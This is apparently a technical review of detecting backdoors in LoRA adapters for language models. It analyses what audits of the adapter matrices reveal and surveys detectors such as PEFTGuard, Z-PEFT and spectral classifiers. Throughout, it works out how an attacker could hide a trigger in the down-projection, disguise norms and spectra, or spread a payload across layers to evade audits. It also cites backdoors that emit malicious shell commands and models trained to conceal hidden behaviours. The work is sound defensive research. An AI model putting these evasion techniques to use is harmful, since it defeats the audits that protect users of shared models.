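Han and colleagues instead convert each adapter to a standard form. They write B as Q_B·R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A·R_A, where the columns of Q_B and Q_A are perpendicular unit vectors and R_B and R_A are small r × r matrices. They then compute the singular value decomposition of R_B·R_Aᵀ, which, combined with Q_B and Q_A, gives the decomposition of the whole update. In their test this took 0.8 milliseconds per pair, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full product, and the results agreed to within rounding error. The standard form lists each output direction with its input direction and strength, and it is unique except for sign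 flips and ties between equal strengths. When they gave their network the raw factors instead, its results fell nearly to the level of the other networks that used raw factors.

Removing the ambiguity did not guarantee good results. On adapters trained on emotion categories, GL-net had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing, and even Han and colleagues' method reached only 0.61.

All of these methods need A as well as B. The strength of an output direction, for instance, depends on both matrices, so an auditor cannot recover it from B alone. Using these methods to fix the faults of an up-projection-only audit therefore means examining A, which that audit was meant to skip.

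Comparing column spaces is the exception because the result is the same for B and BM. The similarity score of Zhu and colleagues and the principal angles in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* both make this comparison using only B. However, a column space doesn't rank its directions, so the direction that produces nearly all of the adapter's effect counts the same as one that A hardly ever activates.

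### What each measurement can reveal

The table groups common measurements of B by which kinds of M leave them unchanged. A diagonal M only rescales the columns of B, while a rotation mixes them without changing B's overall size.

| Measurement of B | Rescaled columns | Rotated columns | Any M | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Changes | Same | Changes | Neither trigger nor payload |
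| Spectrum | Changes | Same | Changes | Neither trigger nor payload |
| Cosine similarity between columns | Same, apart from sign | Can change | Can change | Neither trigger nor payload |
| Top tokens for each column | Same, unless the sign flips | Can change | Can change | Payload, if the maker has not mixed the columns |
| Overlap of the column space with a chosen direction or another adapter | Same | Same | Same | Payload, if the auditor has the right comparison |

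One small exception to the first two rows is that the rank of B, which is the number of nonzero singular values, is the same for every M. An unusual norm or spectrum can also be a reason to look more closely at an adapter from a known training process. But it doesn't indicate what the adapter does, and an attacker can make the norm or spectrum look normal with a suitable M.

The columns of B can be read directly as tokens only where the adapted layer adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector from which the model computes its next token. In an attention layer, B can instead change the queries and keys, which determine which earlier tokens the model attends to and don't translate directly into vocabulary. The payload test by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues avoided this problem because it used an attention output layer.

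Column-space overlap is therefore the most defensible measurement of B alone. Zhu and colleagues found that adapters trained on the same task from different seeds had similar column spaces, so an auditor could compare a new adapter's column space with those of clean adapters for its advertised task. This might expose a payload that needs an extra direction, but it would miss one that uses the same directions as the advertised task.

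### Triggers that the frozen model detects

None of these measurements detects a trigger at the layer where the adapter writes, but the direction B writes can sometimes be indirectly related to the trigger. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* includes a task in which a model should take risks when a trigger is present and play safe otherwise. The experimenters trained a single vector and added it at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. Accuracy was still close to 100 percent on new examples of the same kind.

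The experimenters suggest that the vector changes the last token's queries in the frozen attention layers so that the token attends to the trigger, if there is one, and that the trigger's own representation then pushes the model towards risk. To test this, they restored the token's original queries in every layer from a given point onwards. The backdoor stopped working when they did this for all layers. They call the evidence preliminary.

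An adapter could produce such a vector with an A that responds about equally to every input, so A would contain no trigger detector either. The trigger condition would arise from the match between the written direction and the frozen attention weights. An auditor with the base model might in principle work back from that direction to the tokens it makes the model attend to, but would still need A to determine when and how strongly the adapter writes that direction.

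### The exact blind spot

B does not algebraically constrain any entry of A, and if B's columns are independent, every change to A changes the update. Two adapters with the same B can therefore respond to different inputs or shift the layer's output in opposite directions on the same input, and either one has no effect if its A is zero.

Two adapters with the same up-projection can also behave identically on every ordinary input. In the rank-one example, a third adapter could have the same b = (1, 0) and the down-projection a = (1, 0, 1). When the third feature is 0, this adapter behaves exactly like the harmless first one. On the triggered input (0.7, 0.2, 1), the first adapter adds 0.7 to the first output and the third adds 1.7.

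## What hiding the trigger in the down-projection requires and costs

Because B places no limit on A, an attacker could choose a B that looks ordinary and encode both the advertised task and the trigger in A. But a B chosen for its appearance may contain little of the output direction that the payload needs. How much this hinders the attack depends on how much B's column space overlaps with the payload and how much of the required behavior the frozen base model already produces.

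### The best A for a fixed B

The best A for a B fixed at U, already mentioned above, comes from Lemma 4.2 of Zhu and colleagues. The lemma also gives the squared error that remains:

A* = Uᵀ·Δ

error = d_out·σ² + Tr(Δ·Σ·Δᵀ) − Tr(Uᵀ·Δ·Σ·Δᵀ·U)

As before, Δ is the ideal weight change, Σ is the covariance of the inputs, and U has perpendicular columns of length 1. σ² is the noise in each output number, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first trace is the average squared length of the output change Δ would produce, and the second is the part of it that lies in U's column space. The proof is essentially Pythagoras' theorem, which splits the squared error for every input into a part inside that space and a part outside it. A* reduces the inside part to the noise, and no choice of A affects the outside part.

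For example, suppose a layer has three inputs, the third being the trigger, and two outputs. The ideal change copies the first input to the first output and the trigger to the second. If B has to be (0.6, 0.8), the best A is (0.6, 0, 0.8). On the trigger alone, the adapter then adds (0.48, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so it produces only 64 percent of the payload and also disturbs the first output. On the ordinary input (1, 0, 0), it adds (0.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0), so it also does worse on the advertised task, and part of the error is in the payload's direction.

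The covariance Σ appears in the error but not in A*, so training A with B frozen avoids the compromise between rare and common inputs that B must make when A is frozen. The best A is the same whether the trigger appears in one training example in ten or one in ten thousand. If an input direction never occurs in training, the error does not depend on A's response to it. Rarity still slows learning, which matters because real training stops after a limited number of steps. In principle, though, fixing B limits the output directions available to the attacker without stopping A from responding to a rare input, which puts the defender at a disadvantage.

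The column space of a random U contains, on average, a fraction r/d_out of the desired change. Zhu and colleagues use this to prove that when the width is much larger than the rank, freezing a random B hurts performance at least as much as freezing a random A, with high probability.

### Experiments with a frozen B

The same paper reports results for real adapters built this way, with only A trained and B frozen at random perpendicular columns. The table gives some of these results, and higher scores are better throughout. All the adapters have rank 8 except two of the summarisers, which have rank 16 to make up for training one matrix instead of two.

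| Model and test | Only A trained | Only B trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.3 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, RTE (the same question, far less training data) | 77.1 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 58.7 | 67.5 | 64.4 |
| BART-large, XSum news summaries (word overlap) | 42.4 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
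| Vision transformer, OfficeHome, same image style as in training | 72.4 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| Vision transformer, PACS, sketches after training on cartoons | 29.7 | 40.4 | 49.9 |

Compared with freezing A, freezing B did not lower the score on MNLI but lowered it by almost nine points on CoLA. The average score over the seven GLUE tests was 2.3 points lower at rank 8 and 1.6 points lower at rank 16. The score on RTE also fell, but RTE has the same kind of question as MNLI, so that loss may come from slower learning on a small dataset rather than from an output space that cannot express the answer. The loss was small on a larger model, Llama-2-7B. Tuned on general instructions at rank 32, it scored 44.5 on the knowledge test MMLU with B frozen, 44.8 with ordinary LoRA and 43.1 without an adapter.

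Freezing B at the uniform random values of standard LoRA, instead of using perpendicular columns, lowered the rank-8 GLUE average from 85.1 to 64.4 and the CoLA score to zero, although the paper describes the two choices as essentially equivalent. Scale is a plausible cause. Applying the usual rule for A to B unchanged gives each column a length of about 6.5 in a layer of width 1,024, instead of 1. A larger B can express exactly as much as a smaller one, but it magnifies the effect of every update to A and can make training unstable.

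These scores are far better than you would expect from the lemma alone. At rank 8 and width 1,024, a random B keeps 0.8 percent of a prescribed weight change, so if each task needed one particular Δ in each layer, the adapters would have learned almost nothing. They learned nearly as well as usual on several tests, so many different weight changes must work, and training finds some that fit the directions B allows.

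All these tasks are benign. A payload that makes the model print one exact string may tolerate fewer substitutes than a grammar judgement does, but the experiments do not measure this.

### The price of an unrelated output direction

The worst case for the attacker is a payload that requires one particular direction w in one layer, when the column space of B is unrelated to w. If w has length 1, its projection p onto a random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has a squared length of about r/d. For a width of 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is 1/256, so p has a length of about 1/16.

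The solution with the least error, as in Lemma 4.2, is to write p itself. That moves the output only 1/256 of a unit along w. To move it a full unit, the adapter has to write 256 times as much, which is a vector of length 16. In general,

length of the output change per unit along w = 1/‖p‖ ≈ √(d/r)

No shorter vector in the subspace works. The length of 16 is only typical, and about two-thirds of random subspaces give a length between 14 and 20. At rank 256, the length falls to 4.

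Of this vector's squared length of 256, only 1 lies along w. The other 255 comes from components that push the output in directions unrelated to the payload. If A outputs almost nothing on ordinary inputs, these components appear only when the trigger is present. They then make the adapter's output unusually large and can garble the payload.

In practice, A rarely outputs exactly zero on ordinary inputs. Suppose one of its rows responds with 1 to triggered inputs and 0.05 to ordinary ones. If w is in B's column space, ordinary inputs receive a push of 0.05, which may go unnoticed. If B is unrelated to w, the same 0.05 response produces a push of 0.8. An attacker who wants to preserve benign accuracy therefore needs A to separate triggered from ordinary inputs more sharply when B fits the payload badly.

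Using many layers reduces the combined length of the vector needed for a given push along w. Each module that writes directly into the residual stream can supply a share of the push, while the wasted parts of the modules' outputs point in unrelated directions and largely fail to add up. With n modules, the combined length falls to about √(d/(n·r)). A model with 32 layers has 64 such modules, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part of each layer, so at width 4,096 and rank 16 the combined length is about 2. This estimate assumes that each contribution reaches the end of the model unchanged, but later layers transform it, which could help or hinder the attacker.

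In experiments with an unconstrained B, higher rank also went with stronger backdoors. Lelle trained adapters on 25 poisoned examples at ranks 8, 16 and 32. The trigger worked 52.8 percent of the time on average at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy stayed between 95.4 and 96.6 percent. Liang and colleagues varied the rank from 4 to 512 on BERT-large and likewise found that resistance to backdoors fell as the rank rose. Their comparison isolates the effect of rank less well, because the high-rank runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the low-rank ones. If rank 8 already limits a backdoor when both matrices are free, it should limit it more when B is constrained.

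### Payloads that fit the task's own directions

The required length of √(d/r) applies to a payload unrelated to B, but many payloads are closely related to the advertised task. Lelle's payload, for example, is the verdict "harmless", which an honest adapter for the same job must also be able to give. A clean B for the task should therefore contain most of what the payload needs, and the attacker only has to make A activate it on the wrong inputs. If B's column space contains a share s of the payload direction, the required length is 1/√s, or about 1.4 when s is one half.

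*Suppression Is Not Erasure* provides a partial test with a different kind of payload. Its main adapter answers technical instructions, but produces a malicious shell command when a trigger follows the prompt. For each of 165 modules, the paper compared the direction in which the trigger changes the adapter's output most with the main direction of its output on clean prompts. The squared cosine between them averaged 0.55, compared with an expected 0.125 for two random directions within an 8-dimensional column space. By this measure, the backdoor and the ordinary task, which were learned together, used much the same output directions, even though a shell command is not a typical answer.

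The overlap figure probably overstates how similar the two behaviours are. Harmless polite endings such as "thank you" also changed the adapter's output mainly along B's strongest singular direction, with a median cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the real trigger set. B amplifies inputs most strongly along that direction, so almost any two inputs will produce overlapping outputs. More importantly, the overlap is between two directions inside a poisoned adapter's B, so it does not show that the payload would fit into the B of a clean adapter for the same task.

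The paper also reports a more relevant test, which combined the poisoned adapter's A with a column space from a benign adapter. The trigger then worked 0% of the time. However, the A in this hybrid had been trained with a different B and wasn't retrained for the new one. The hybrid's update was also much smaller, with a norm of 0.72 against 4.38 for the poisoned adapter. The result shows that A and B have to match each other, but not whether an attacker could succeed by training A for the benign B from the start.

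### Whether A has to detect the trigger

Some part of the model must distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones, but the down-projection matrix A need not do this alone. One common interpretation of LoRA adapters gives this role to A. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-one adapter as a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal state, with a strength that A sets for each input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends this to higher ranks, treating A's rows as conditions and B's columns as the responses to them. It offers this as a hypothesis about what its own adapters learn.

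Even on this reading, A may need to compute very little. By the middle of a language model, the frozen layers have already turned the tokens into a detailed representation of the text. If that representation contains a direction for the trigger, one row of A aligned with it is enough. Lelle's results are consistent with this. The adapters described earlier reacted to "RFC", but adapters for a small Llama model, trained on the same trigger phrase, reacted to its first word, "per". Prefixes beginning with "per" triggered them 90 percent of the time, and other prefixes 5 percent. The same poisoned data therefore produced different detectors on different base models, as we would expect if adapters use features the base model already has.

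Lelle also tried to trace the backdoor's path through the model. The experiment ran one poisoned adapter on triggered inputs and replaced the output of one type of layer, in four neighbouring blocks at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. Replacing the final feed-forward layer's output in blocks 18 to 21 reduced the attack's success rate from 73 percent to 3 percent. Replacing the attention value layer's output never reduced it below 47 percent. These results show where the signal passes, but each replacement removes both what the layer's own adapter adds and what has arrived from earlier layers. The experiment therefore cannot establish where the model first detects the trigger, or whether a particular A matrix detects it.

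*Suppression Is Not Erasure* comes closer to testing the individual matrices. In each module, it deleted some of the eight intermediate values between A and B. Deleting the two that reacted most to the trigger reduced the attack's success rate from 60.4 percent to zero, but deleting two at random reduced it to 5.4 percent. Almost any damage of this size disabled the backdoor, so the test is weak evidence that a few particular rows of A carry the trigger.

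The risk-taking backdoor described earlier needed only a constant vector, which suggests that A could sometimes do without a detector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* argues that many LoRA adapters amount to such a constant shift, and it supports this in two ways, one stronger than the other.

The finding that an adapter's vectors nearly all lie along one line is weak evidence for a constant shift, since cosine similarity ignores length. A rank-one adapter always writes along a single line, even if its A detects the trigger perfectly, outputting 0 on every ordinary input and 1 on the trigger. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that trained rank-64 adapters on single feed-forward layers of Gemma 3 12B, then replaced each adapter with the average of the vectors it added. On a task about an unnamed numerical function, this fixed vector matched the adapter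 in early layers, although its results varied more and generalised less well. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly extracts one main direction per layer from the changes an adapter makes at the last 20 tokens and uses it as a steering vector.

A LoRA adapter cannot produce a constant shift as simply as the experimenters did. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a constant vector is the same as changing a layer's bias, the fixed list of numbers that some layers add to their output. The product BA has no bias and only multiplies its input, so its output can be constant only if A responds to a component that all inputs share. The experimenters also added their backdoor vector only at the last token before the answer, whereas an adapter acts on every token. Its A would have to respond only at that position, or the shift would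 have to be harmless at the other tokens.

The evidence for a backdoor without a detector is also limited to one kind of behaviour, choosing between a safe and a risky option, which the base model already represents. No comparable result shows a constant shift that makes a model print an arbitrary string only after an arbitrary phrase. The risk-taking task was designed to test whether a model could report that it had a backdoor, and in that test both the vector and the LoRA adapter did worse than the original model.

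If the adapter has a trigger detector in A, an auditor can look for a direction that responds to the trigger. A constant shift leaves no such direction, but it acts on every prompt, so the auditor can observe it without knowing the trigger. Which prompts trigger the backdoor also depends on the direction the shift writes, so auditing B might reveal more about this kind of backdoor than about one with a sharp detector in A.

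### Four kinds of training constraint

An attacker who knows about an audit of B could constrain training so that B passes. There are four main kinds of constraint. The drawbacks given here follow from algebra, except those measured in experiments with a frozen B on benign tasks.

If B is copied unchanged from a clean adapter, it passes any audit of B alone that the clean adapter would pass. Keeping B fixed mainly constrains the payload, which can use only the output directions that B already provides. Benign accuracy need not drop much, because A can treat ordinary inputs as the clean adapter did and use a separate input direction for the trigger. Accuracy drops to the extent that ordinary inputs overlap with that direction.

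The constraint leaves several traces. A has to encode everything that distinguishes the malicious adapter from the clean one. Because B is not zero, A also receives a gradient from the first step, so it may move further from its starting values than in ordinary training. A copied B has exactly the same column space as its source, whereas the adapters that Zhu and colleagues trained separately on one task had only similar column spaces. An auditor who finds the source can subtract its update from the suspect one. With equal scales, the difference is B·(A − A_source), which isolates what the attacker changed. A random B avoids that comparison, but it lacks the directions that clean adapters for the task have in common.

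**Keeping B near a reference** while letting it move slightly would preserve its approximate size, its spectrum and most of its column space, and it gives the payload somewhat more room. Suppose the reference B has columns of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other and to the payload direction w, and the attacker adds 0.1·w to one of them. The column space now contains about 1 percent of w, and a unit of payload requires an output change of length 10. If the attacker adds 0.5·w instead, the share rises to 20 percent and the length falls to 2.2. The required output change therefore shrinks quickly as the limit on B loosens.

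A strict limit on B is much like fixing B, and leads to the same large responses in A and the same wasted output. A loose limit leaves a visible change in B's column space, which an auditor with a good reference could detect if clean adapters for the task vary less than the attacker's B does. The constraint's success therefore depends on how much clean adapters vary, and the similarity scores from Zhu and colleagues are too few and too narrow to establish that.

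**Keeping B's summary statistics in a normal range** is the weakest constraint, and the attacker gives up almost nothing to meet it. Reparametrisation can bring B's norm and spectrum into that range without changing the payload or the benign task.

Rewriting B and A leaves the update BA unchanged, along with any traces in it. In Lelle's adapters, which had no such constraint, poisoning raised the average norm of BA by 1.9 to 2.9 percent in the feed-forward layers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found their signal in the spectrum of the product. The rewritten matrices cannot both be made arbitrarily small, because the product of their largest singular values is at least the largest singular value of BA. If the attacker makes B smaller, A has to grow. If the payload needs an output of length 16, A has to supply whatever part of that factor B does not. This would change the ratio between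 the norms of B and A, which Lelle also measured, but an honest maker's unusual settings could change it in the same way.

**Activations kept smooth.** The attacker might instead train the adapter to behave evenly while it runs, so that triggered prompts do not stand out. This constrains neither matrix directly, and B may end up looking quite unusual. It conflicts more directly with the payload than the other constraints do. At a given layer, the difference that the trigger makes to the adapter's output is

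B·A·(h_triggered − h_ordinary)

and making this difference ten times smaller makes the payload's push at that layer ten times weaker. Rescaling A and B does not help, because it changes the intermediate values for ordinary and triggered prompts by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them alone. (In all 75 adapters that *LoRAScan* compared, triggered prompts produced larger spikes in the output of A than clean ones did.)

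The attacker can spread the push over many layers and tokens so that each contributes only a little, but an auditor can add up the same small contributions that the backdoor relies on. The attacker can instead use a constant shift, which produces no difference between prompts with and without the trigger at the layer where the adapter writes. However, this shift interferes with the benign task because it applies to every prompt, and a difference still appears in later layers, where the frozen model reacts to the trigger. Neither method removes the update from the weights.

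Combining constraints can make the attack even harder. An unrelated, fixed B requires large outputs on triggered prompts, which conflicts with keeping activations smooth. A payload that uses the task's own output directions in many layers at moderate rank avoids most of this conflict. Keeping B clean then adds little difficulty for the attacker, the activations need not jump sharply, and the remaining evidence lies mainly in which inputs A responds to.

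## Auditing the product of the two matrices

The product BA shows how strongly the adapter responds to particular inputs, which B alone does not. In one example, B has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and A has the rows (0, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 0), where the third input feature is the trigger. B's columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so both of its singular values are 1. In BA, the trigger produces an output of length 5 and the first feature an output of length 1, so the singular values are 5 and 1. The largest makes up 5/6 of their sum, a top share of 0.83. If both rows of A had length 1, the top share would be 0.50, but an auditor who looked only at B would see no difference.

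For any adapter, the squares of the update's nonzero singular values are the nonzero eigenvalues of a small r × r matrix,

(BᵀB)·(AAᵀ)

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it does not turn. BᵀB contains the dot products between B's columns, and AAᵀ contains those between A's rows. An audit that examines only the up-projection can compute BᵀB but not AAᵀ. In the example, BᵀB is the identity and AAᵀ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal, which gives singular values of 5 and 1.

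Rewriting the adapter as BM and M⁻¹A changes both of these small matrices but not the eigenvalues of their product. In the earlier example, the dot products of the new B form a matrix with rows (10, 7) and (7, 5), and those of the new A form one with rows (5, −7) and (−7, 10). The product of these two matrices is the identity, so the update's two nonzero singular values are both still 1.

### Computing the spectrum cheaply

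An auditor doesn't need to write out the full update to find its spectrum. The factors that Han and colleagues compute for their standard form, B = Q_B·R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A·R_A (the QR factorisation), serve equally well for an audit:

B·A = Q_B·(R_B·R_Aᵀ)·Q_Aᵀ

Q_B and Q_A have orthonormal columns, so the r × r matrix between Q_B and Q_Aᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as the whole update. In the example, R_B is the identity and R_A is diagonal with entries 5 and 1, so the middle matrix has singular values 5 and 1. The columns of Q_A are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The first is the input direction for the singular value 5, and it is the trigger.

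In Han and colleagues' test, this route was about 90 times as fast as decomposing the full product.

### Detectors trained on known backdoors

*PEFTGuard* (2024) uses every entry of the product. Sun and colleagues multiply the two LoRA matrices to get the full update to each query and value matrix in every attention layer, then stack the updates. For Llama-2-7B, the stack has 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.1 billion numbers. They train a neural network on labelled stacks to classify adapters as clean or backdoored.

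The examples come from PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters that Sun and colleagues built for the purpose. For the backdoored adapters, 5 percent of the training data was poisoned. The triggers include rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure, and a biblical writing style. On new adapters with the kinds of backdoor it had seen in training, PEFTGuard was 98 to 100 percent accurate for every dataset and attack. It reached 97 percent accuracy with only 100 training adapters. A version trained only on adapters of rank 256 was at least 96 percent accurate at ranks from 8 to 2,048.

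Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce the adapter to 20 numbers. They look at a single layer, the 21st, and compute five statistics for each of its four attention updates (query, key, value and output):

- the largest singular value;
- the norm of the update;
- the top share;
- the spectral entropy, which is low when a few singular values dominate;
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

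They hypothesize that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, and that such a rule concentrates the update in a few strong directions. Concentration lowers the entropy of the singular values. In the two-row example, the entropy is 0.45 for singular values of 5 and 1, and 0.69 for two equal values.

For each of three model families, they trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the 20 numbers, on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It then classified 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters without error. The norm and the largest singular value contributed little, with average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.65 when used alone. (In Lelle's study, norms of BA separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly.) The most useful statistic was the top share on Qwen, the entropy on Gemma and the kurtosis on Llama, so an auditor cannot rely on the same statistic for every model.

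These test adapters came from the same training recipes as the calibration set and had the same two triggers. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, or about 6,000 false alarms among 100,000 clean adapters.

The choice of layer matters too. A combined score for how easily clean and poisoned adapters could be told apart was 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.07 at layer 9. Because the detector reads only one layer's attention updates, it cannot detect a backdoor that sits entirely in other layers or in the feed-forward part of the model.

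The search for payload words by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, described earlier, also used the product. At 3 percent poisoning, the first payload word ranked 9.59 on average, but at 1 percent the search found almost nothing. The classifier still caught every poisoned test adapter, including those with 1 percent poisoning, so a backdoor can affect the spectrum even when the search can't find its payload words.

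### Attacks that were not in the training data

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks missing from their training data, because an auditor of public adapters can't expect every attacker to use a familiar kind of backdoor. An attention layer divides its work among parallel units called heads. Each head h has its own rows of B, written B_h, while all the heads share A. The Z-PEFT detector computes the spectrum of each block B_h·A and keeps 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics. For one 4,096-by-4,096 update with 32 heads, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with 512. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored.

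The table shows AUROCs for adapters trained on a news-classification dataset, with the detector trained on three of the four attacks and tested on the fourth. The second-to-last column comes from Sun and colleagues' own tests on the same four attacks, and its mean is calculated from their results.

| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, fused version | Single layer, five statistics |
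|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT's lead over PEFTGuard depends on a 24-hour limit on PEFTGuard's training. Pitzalis and colleagues could not hold PEFTGuard's training data in memory, so they loaded adapters one by one and reached the limit before finishing the third pass through the data. Sun and colleagues had already improved PEFTGuard's results on unknown attacks by changing the training objective and averaging three trained classifiers. That version does slightly better than Z-PEFT on average, though the two groups didn't test under matched conditions. Z-PEFT has a clearer advantage in training time, since the whole procedure took 31 minutes.

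The low scores in the last column come from a different version of the single-layer detector than the one that achieved perfect separation. PADBench contains only query and value matrices, and Pitzalis and colleagues used five statistics in total, not 20. Their result still shows that a small summary of one layer can drop to the level of guessing when the attack changes.

A high AUROC doesn't give the auditor a usable threshold. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard only on the fixed-sentence attack and tested it on the biblical-style one, the AUROC was 0.965 but the accuracy was 64 percent. The detector ranked most backdoored adapters above clean ones, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. Pitzalis and colleagues avoid this problem in their accuracy figures by using the number of backdoored test adapters to set the cutoff, but a real auditor wouldn't know that number.

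Z-PEFT also had two clear failures. One involved a set of adapters called Alpaca, whose backdoor makes the model produce toxic text when the input contains the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp". When Pitzalis and colleagues left this set out of a large and varied training collection, the AUROC on Alpaca was 0.635, even though the collection contained a related attack with a different trigger. When they included Alpaca adapters in the training data, the AUROC was 1.000.

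The other failure concerned AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training. A detector trained on other kinds of adapter had an AUROC of 0.263 on AdaLoRA, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it tended to rate backdoored adapters as safer than clean ones. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA, scored 0.000. Both detectors worked perfectly once their training data included AdaLoRA, so the product does contain evidence of the backdoor. However, a pattern that indicates a backdoor under one training method can indicate a clean adapter under another, and the attacker chooses the method.

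Model size may be another obstacle. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the AUROC of weight-based adapter detection fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Recognising how an adapter was trained

A study of adapters without triggers shows the dependence on training method even more clearly. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) analysed 38 adapters for one Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Ten were trained in the ordinary way on good answers. Fourteen were trained with reversed preferences using DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. Eight of these learned to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Paul made another ten without training by writing steering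 directions straight into the LoRA matrices, and the remaining four came from an earlier pilot.

Paul computed each update BA's norms, measures of its spectral shape, and the cosines between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression separated healthy from altered adapters with an AUROC of 1.00, and also distinguished the two DPO goals perfectly. It weighted the output directions most heavily, about 10 times as much as spectral shape and 30 times as much as the norms. The norms mainly tracked training duration.

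The classifier could have separated healthy from DPO adapters just by recognising DPO, because every healthy adapter came from supervised training. Comparing the two DPO goals avoids this problem, but that test used only five adapters. When Paul applied a classifier trained on DPO adapters to the steering ones, the AUROC was 0.00 because the classifier rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. The steering adapters were broken and produced incoherent text, so this reversal may not occur with working adapters.

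The hidden-trigger attack trains A against a frozen B instead of using standard LoRA training. None of these collections include backdoored adapters made that way, so the high detection rates on them may not hold for this attack, even though the detectors use both matrices.

### Keeping only the strongest component

The product can also help an auditor who is willing to run the model. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with LoRA adapters, covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as giving only positive feedback to certain users. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. In one informal experiment, researchers decomposed each update, kept only its strongest singular component and put the reduced adapter back into the model. They then asked it 15 questions about possible quirks and gave another language model ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

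The idea was that the strongest component might contain the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones the training to conceal it. Most updates in the adapter examined had one dominant component. The guesser succeeded in 85 to 98 percent of cases for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 18 to 38 percent for models that had learned it from example conversations. Before any training to conceal the behaviour, the first group had also confessed to it far more often (59 percent against 10.5 percent), so the method may work mainly on models that can describe their own behaviour.

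Results were much weaker for a separate model with 52 learned biases. The guesser identified none of the biases when given one component, and three when given two or three components. Backdoors are also difficult to audit this way because the model may neither show nor describe the payload when the questions don't contain the trigger.

Unlike deleting a column of B, keeping only the strongest component of BA gives the same result however the maker split the product into B and A, unless two components tie for strongest. But the strongest component isn't always the relevant one. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitors models along singular directions of their weight changes. In one example, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from ordinary prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who kept only the strongest would have discarded it.

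### Triggers that leave the spectrum unchanged

A spectrum shows how strongly the update acts but not which inputs it acts on. Suppose we keep B from the example but change A's rows from (0, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 0) to (0, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The singular values (5 and 1) and the output directions stay the same, but the adapter now responds strongly to the second feature and not at all to the trigger.

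More generally, if Q is any rotation of the input space, replacing A with AQ changes which inputs the adapter responds to but leaves every singular value and output direction unchanged. An audit therefore can't determine from the spectrum alone which inputs the adapter responds to. This is not a practical way to build a backdoor, because a random rotation would usually ruin the adapter's performance on its advertised task.

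The rotation would leave all of Paul's features unchanged, and all of Z-PEFT's too if the query and value matrices were rotated the same way. It would also preserve four of the five statistics in the single-layer detector, all except kurtosis, which depends on the update's individual entries. PEFTGuard takes in all the entries, so it could in principle use input directions, although Sun and colleagues don't show that it does. The spectral detectors succeed because backdoor training often changes an update's strength and concentration, but they don't identify a trigger.

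An auditor can look for the trigger on the input side of the same product. Let x be the vector that reaches a layer when the model reads a particular token. The size of the update's response to that token is

‖B·A·x‖

In the original two-row example, this measure is 5 for the trigger and 1 for the first feature. Khilar uses a similar measure to rank every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model. The method obtains x by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral sentence openings, then averages the size of the response over the layer's input matrices.

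The raw ranking is almost useless because many tokens respond strongly after any fine-tuning of the same base model. Rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a small set of clean fine-tunes. With this comparison, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for instance, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

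All of Khilar's suspect models were full fine-tunes, most with fewer than 400 million parameters, and the task was artificial. The reading also doesn't locate the whole backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time.

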